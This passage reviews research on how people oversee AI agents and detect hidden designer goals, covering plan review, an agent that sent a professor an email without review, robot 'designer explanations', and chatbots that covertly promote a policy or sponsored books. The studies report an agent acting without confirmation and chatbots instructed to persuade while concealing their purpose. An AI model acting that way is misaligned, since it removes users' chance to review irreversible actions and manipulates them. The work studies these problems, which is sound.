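A smaller study by a different team suggests that checking can decline within a single session. He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, asked 13 people from an industrial research lab to repair plans for answering questions such as how many chapters the average Harry Potter book has. Each plan divided a question among specialised agents, such as one that searched the web and one that did calculations. The plans, some of which contained errors, appeared as diagrams in which participants could inspect each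 step and its output.

The participants were experienced and fairly sceptical. Before the study, they rated their trust in language models' answers at 3.62 out of 7 and their habit of checking those answers at 5.31. They examined intermediate results carefully early in the session, but as they grew tired, they began to accept plausible results without checking them. They also came to trust the system's automatic editing tools more during the session. Sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes, so fatigue is a reasonable explanation, although the researchers inferred it from observation and didn't test it separately.

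Each participant used two versions of the system, one with basic editing tools and one with more advanced ones. The finished plans were nearly complete, scoring 2.90 out of 3 with the basic tools and 2.81 with the advanced ones, but only 71% and 64% of the final answers, respectively, were correct. A plan can list every necessary step and still lead to a wrong answer, for instance because an agent looks up the wrong figure, and a user who checks only the plan won't notice the error.

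Telling a language model about a mistake in a plan doesn't guarantee a good repair. In one benchmark, models received faulty plans for maths problems along with written corrections. Their revised plans led to a correct answer 84% of the time when they rewrote the whole plan, but only 54.5% of the time when they rewrote just the faulty part without seeing the rest. A user who asks for a correction therefore needs to reread the whole plan.

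### An agent that acts without asking

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, studied what happens when users can't approve a plan first. Twenty computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. They gave it five tasks: finding a payment deadline, emailing a professor, comparing internship offers, planning a schedule and checking a coursework submission. After each task, the students answered questions on five-point scales.

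Students trusted the agent least with the email task, rating their trust at 3.10, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks. They rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65 for the email, while no other task scored above 2.85. Both differences between the email and the submission check were significant, even though the researchers considered the submission check to have higher stakes. The researchers suggest that students were more cautious about the email because it reached another person and couldn't be taken back, but they acknowledge that the two tasks also differ in other ways.

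The instructions had told the agent to send the email, and most students thought the email was adequate. Yet all 20 commented that the agent had sent it without checking with them. One said they had told the agent to send the email but still expected a chance to review it, because they might have wanted to add or remove some context. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file as well as giving them the schedule. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted without permission, even when it did the job well.

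The chat window showed the agent's actions and reasoning, but this evidently didn't give students the warning they wanted. When asked which safeguards they would like, 15 of the 20 chose better previews of the agent's actions. They were asking to see the agent's plan more than its justification. A student who doesn't know that the agent is about to create a file needs to see "Save the schedule as a file" before it happens, and a good reason given afterwards doesn't replace that.

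The study didn't include a version with previews, so it provides evidence that students wanted them but not of what students would have learned from them. Students also rated how well they had understood, before the agent acted, what it would do. The average rating was lowest for the email (3.20) and highest for finding the deadline (4.00), but the differences between tasks weren't significant.

### What users can catch anyway

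Users can spot a wrong step by comparing the plan with their request, even if they don't know why the model wrote that step. One task in the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment was to set an alarm for 7:30 every weekday morning, then move Thursday's alarm to 8:00 in the evening. If the plan reads "Set Thursday's alarm for 8:00 a.m.", the user can see that the agent has misread the request and correct the plan before the agent acts. This works as long as the agent will do what the plan lists, whether or not the plan causes it to do so.

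Reasons can expose mistakes in the same way. Suppose a travel agent program writes "I'm booking the early flight because your meeting is tomorrow", when the meeting is next week. The user can now see that the date is wrong and correct it. This is worth doing even if the date didn't affect the choice of flight, because the program may use the same date when it books the hotel. But if the date didn't affect the choice, correcting it may not change the flight, so the user should check the revised booking as well as the revised explanation.

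This is a strong case for showing users the text, especially before an action they can't undo. It applies mostly to plans, and it depends on the agent following the plan it displays. A designer can make that more likely by using an executor that carries out only the displayed steps, and by having the agent stop and show a new plan when it needs to do something else.

Checking the plan for errors is less helpful to a user who wonders whether the screen influenced the robot. Either corridor gets the parcel to Room 12, so comparing "Take left corridor" with the request won't reveal a mistake. If the robot runs on a language model, moving the screen and watching where the robot goes is a better way to test the screen's influence than asking the robot for its reasons.

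## When the justification leaves out the designer's goal

Moving the screen shows whether it affects the robot's choice of corridor, but not whether anybody else has an interest in it. Suppose the robot's only goal is speed, and each corridor takes 10 steps. The building's manager, who earns money from the screen in the left corridor, puts a bench in the right one. Walking around the bench adds two steps, so the robot now goes left on every trip. If the screen moved to the right corridor, the robot would still go left, because the screen has never affected its choice.

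"The left corridor is the quicker route" is now a true justification. It gives the robot's whole goal and correctly explains why the planner chose the route. But the user still doesn't know why the right corridor is slower, or that somebody wanted it to be. *Who Am I Dealing With?* (Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered, 2025) argues that such explanations can unintentionally deceive people, because they direct attention to the robot and away from the person who arranged its options. The paper proposes adding a *designer explanation*, which tells the user what the designer wanted and which design choices brought it about.

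### How a designer explanation works

In the formal version, the designer has a goal, G_D, and can change the starting situation, for example by placing boxes or turning the robot to face another way. The robot then makes its own plan, and the designer succeeds if, for each goal the robot might have, every optimal plan in the changed situation also achieves G_D. So the manager's bench is enough only if it makes the left corridor the best route for every delivery, not just the one to Room 12. Caglar and colleagues call this a special case of mechanism design, the part of game theory that studies how to set rules so that people pursuing their own aims produce the result the rule-maker wants.

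A full explanation has three parts. Let M be the user's picture of the task and π the robot's plan, and let "+" mean applying a set of changes to that picture:

- The *robot explanation*, E_R, makes π optimal in M + E_R. This is ordinary model reconciliation.
- The *model update*, E_μ, adds whatever the user needs to see that every optimal plan in M + E_R + E_μ achieves G_D. The robot's plan must still be optimal.
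- The *counterfactual*, E_κ, changes something the designer controls, so that at least one optimal plan in M + E_R + E_μ + E_κ does not achieve G_D.

For a user who knows about neither the bench nor the screen, the robot explanation could be "A bench in the right corridor adds two steps." The model update would be "An advertising screen hangs in the left corridor", and the counterfactual would be "Without the bench, the right corridor would be just as quick." The user can now see that any robot taking the quickest route had to pass the screen because of the bench. The counterfactual doesn't imply that the robot would go right if someone removed the bench, because the corridors would then be equally long and the condition requires only that one of the best plans avoids the screen.

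The program searches for the explanation with the fewest changes in total. Sometimes no counterfactual exists, for instance when the original layout already served the designer's goal, so the designer had nothing to change.

A more serious limitation is that somebody has to give the program a guess about the designer's goal and a list of the facts the designer controls. Caglar and colleagues expect that designers will often want to hide their influence, so they imagine an outside program that works for the user and starts from such a guess. The three conditions can't confirm the guess, because all three would still hold if the manager had put the bench there so that visitors could sit down.

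In the researchers' own tests, the program produced designer explanations even for problems that had no designer. They ran it on 20 standard planning problems. For each one, they picked at random a fact that the robot's plan had made true and treated it as the designer's goal. A sentence such as "The manager placed the bench so that the robot would pass the screen" therefore gives a purpose that the program has not established.

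To find out whether the manager acted deliberately, the user needs evidence about the manager. Suppose the manager has six buildings, and in every one the bench stands in the corridor without a screen. Someone who ignored the screens would produce this pattern by chance only once in 64 times. If the user had started with a probability of 0.2 that the manager was steering robots past screens, and such a manager would always place the bench this way, the new probability is:

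0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 1/64) ≈ 0.94

### Six robots and their advertisements

Caglar and colleagues tested designer explanations on 120 people, recruited online and divided into three groups of 40. Each participant saw six maps on which a robot had to reach a flag. Three of the maps had a route the robot couldn't complete. The robot recommended a route past some advertisements, and the participant could accept it or choose another. A short video then showed the robot on the chosen route, with each advertisement adding three or four seconds. Because the pay was fixed, the researchers assumed participants would want to finish quickly, and counted the safe route without advertisements as the correct choice.

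One group saw only the recommendation, another also read a robot explanation, and the last group read both a robot explanation and a designer explanation. On one map, the robot explanation was that the robot was too wide for a narrow gap and that its route was one of the shortest. The designer explanation was that the designer wanted the robot to pass the advertisements, so the designer had turned it to face left and placed boxes to narrow the gap.

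Caglar's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems*, gives the wording of the explanations for all six maps. On the three maps with only two routes, the robot explanation was always "The selected path is one of the shortest possible paths to the goal." This gives some information about the path, but not whether the route without advertisements is just as short. One participant complained that the two distances were the same.

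| | No explanation | Robot explanation | Robot and designer explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoided advertisements, two routes | Between the other groups | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Avoided advertisements, three routes | Between the other groups | 35% | 9.2% |
| Chose the impossible route, three routes | 45.8% | 24.2% | 30.9% |
| Average trust in the robot (out of 1) | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Average trust in the designer (out of 1) | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

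People who knew the designer's goal avoided the advertisements far less often than people who had read only the robot's justification. The percentages count choices, and each person made three choices of each kind, so the reported significance (p < 0.001) may be overstated. But even if each person had counted only once, the difference on the two-route maps would be nearly four standard errors, so this doesn't matter much.

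The robot explanations had a practical benefit, since people who had read about a robot's limits chose fewer impossible routes and so failed less often. Those who also read the designer explanation had the same information about the robot but failed slightly more often, perhaps because the extra sentences distracted some of them.

The trust results are less reliable. Caglar and colleagues report that people who read designer explanations trusted the robot significantly more than people who read nothing (p = 0.003), and trusted the designer more than either other group did (p < 0.03 for both). With 40 people per group and standard deviations of about 0.25, a gap of 0.07 would normally give a p-value near 0.2. The researchers probably treated several answers from each person as independent.

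The questionnaire also makes "trust" hard to interpret, because participants rated how far they could predict the designer's choices. The designer-explanation group gave significantly higher ratings than the other two groups (p < 0.01 for both). Someone who has learned that the designer always steers robots towards advertisements could give a high rating without believing that the designer is acting in their interest. But this can't fully explain the group's answers, because they also gave higher ratings when asked directly how much they trusted the designer.

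Satisfaction with the robot explanations was nearly the same in both groups, despite the large difference in what people chose. It averaged 0.61 in the group that read only those explanations and 0.62 in the group that read both kinds.

### Understanding, helping or following orders

Caglar and colleagues think that participants understood the designer's goal so well that they tried to help achieve it, because watching the advertisements was too small a burden to put them off. They base this on participants' written answers about which parts of the explanations were most useful. People who had read only robot explanations rarely mentioned the advertisements, and usually sounded confused when they did. One "didn't understand why the robots would always choose the way that had ads". People who had read designer explanations mentioned the advertisements more often, and several correctly described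 what the designer wanted.

These answers show that people had read the designer explanations, but they are weaker evidence of understanding, because the text stated the goal in the same words on all six maps and participants only had to repeat it. The researchers quote one answer, "the robot and designer will always want it to pass by the Ads", as a sign of accurate understanding, but it is mistaken, because the robot's only goal was to reach the flag. This participant would wrongly expect the robot to seek out advertisements in a building that nobody had arranged.

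Some comments suggest that participants took the designer's goal as an instruction. One chose the advertisements because "otherwise you might be failing the brief", and another didn't know whether they were supposed to see the advertisements or avoid them. They were trying to do the task properly rather than do the designer a favour. Participants on such platforms also depend on researchers to approve their work, and in this study the designer was the research team. Taking the goal as an instruction seems the most plausible explanation for the drop in avoidance, though the evidence for it is a couple of selected comments.

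The short time needed to watch an advertisement can't explain the drop by itself, because it was the same in every group. People who had read only the robot explanation avoided the advertisements in more than half of their choices on the two-route maps, so at least some participants evidently preferred not to see them. But the short viewing time would have made it easier for people to go along with whatever they thought the designer or the researchers wanted.

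On the two-route maps, people who read the robot's justification accepted its recommendation less often than people who read nothing. This contradicts the simplest version of an idea that Caglar and colleagues also consider, that people will accept a recommendation if it comes with any explanation at all, as some research on empty explanations suggests.

A much larger experiment found that learning about a chatbot's hidden purpose can make people harder to influence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. A control group saw no notice, a second group saw a label identifying the chatbot as AI, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its purpose. Support for the policy rose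 by 12.6 points out of 100 in the control group and 13.1 with the label alone, but only 6.3 with the label and instructions.

The label probably made no difference because people knew without it that they were talking to an AI chatbot. At least 98% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, knew this. People who read the instructions did learn something new, and they found the conversation more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

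So disclosing a purpose made people resist in one experiment and comply in the other. The difference in roles fits the instruction reading. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told participants that the chatbot was working for a campaign, so participants had no reason to think that agreeing with it was part of their task. The chatbot's instructions also revealed an attempt at concealment, whereas the designer explanation presented the advertisements as an ordinary aim. Since participants saw all the instructions together, the experiment can't show which part made them resist.

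### Testing whether people understand the designer

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have replicated the robot trial or published a reply to it. Caglar and colleagues suggest making advertisements more costly, paying people to finish quickly and penalising them for choosing impossible routes. These changes would show whether people act differently when they have more to lose, but the researchers would still have to use participants' choices to infer what they understood.

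A direct test could use new maps. After the six scenarios, participants would see a building with the advertisements on the other side and answer two questions:

1. Where will the designer put the boxes?
2. If someone takes all the boxes away, which way will the robot go?

Someone who understands the designer should expect boxes on the route without advertisements. Someone who also understands the robot should expect it to take the shortest route, even if it passes no advertisements. The participant who thought the robot wanted to pass the advertisements would get the second question wrong.

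Experimenters could make the test harder by not stating the designer's goal. They could adapt the Ms. Pacman test by Towers and colleagues and have people pick the designer's goal from a list. The robot would always have the same goal, but one designer would want it to go past advertisements, another would want to protect a new carpet, and a third would have arranged nothing. The list should include innocent and self-serving goals equally often, because people may favour goals that seem natural. When participants in the Ms. Pacman test read only descriptions of the agents' next actions, they chose "survive" for 144 of 400 answers and "lose a life" for 86, although each was correct 100 times.

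Three further versions of the trial could show why people chose the advertisements:

- In one, participants would read that the designer works for an outside advertiser and that they are free to choose any safe route. If they had taken the goal as an instruction, more of them should now avoid the advertisements.
- In another, each advertisement would last 30 seconds. More people should avoid them if the low cost had made it easy to comply.
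- In the last, the designer explanation would be an empty sentence, such as "The designer made several choices about this map." If any added text persuades people, they should accept the advertisements as often as those who read the real explanation.

### Recommendations in a shop

Caglar and colleagues' other example is a recommender system that suggests products in an online shop. It appears to choose products the customer will enjoy, but its designer wants the customer to spend more.

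Suppose a bookshop's program recommends the book that best matches a customer's past purchases. The owner removes a cheap paperback from the catalogue and keeps the expensive hardback. The program then recommends the hardback "because you enjoyed this author's last novel". That statement is true, and it was the program's real reason. Asking for a comparison wouldn't help the customer, because the program can compare the hardback only with other books in the catalogue. A designer explanation would add that the shop makes more money from the hardback and that the program would have recommended the paperback if the owner had kept it.

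The owner could also change the program's scoring to give profitable books extra points. Profit would then be part of the recommender's own goal, and a complete account of its scores would show this. A customer who reads only "because you enjoyed this author's last novel" can't tell the two cases apart.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well customers notice such influence. They had 2,012 regular readers use either a search page or a chatbot to choose an e-book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Afterwards, participants could name any books they thought the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored, or zero if they had noticed no bias.

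| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% | 9.5% |

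The neutral chatbot is most like the manager's bench, because the shop changed only the arrangement of the options. Hardly anyone identified the sponsored books, but the arrangement had little effect on what people chose. The chatbots that tried to persuade people had the shop's aim in their instructions, so an accurate account of their goals would have revealed that aim.

The warning and labels reduced the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, but the difference was not significant. This makes it harder to conclude from the policy experiment that people will resist once they know what a system is trying to do. Salvi and colleagues point out that the low detection score despite the labels suggests many readers hadn't connected "Sponsored" with the chatbot's advice. Others may have understood the connection and wanted the book anyway.

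A final choice somewhat supports that possibility. Participants could keep their book or swap it for a dollar, both before and after the researchers revealed which books were sponsored. In the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points afterward, and most of those who had first decided to keep their book still did. A customer who knows what the shop wants can still decide that the hardback is worth the money, so buying it doesn't show that they misunderstood the shop's goal or acted against their own interests.
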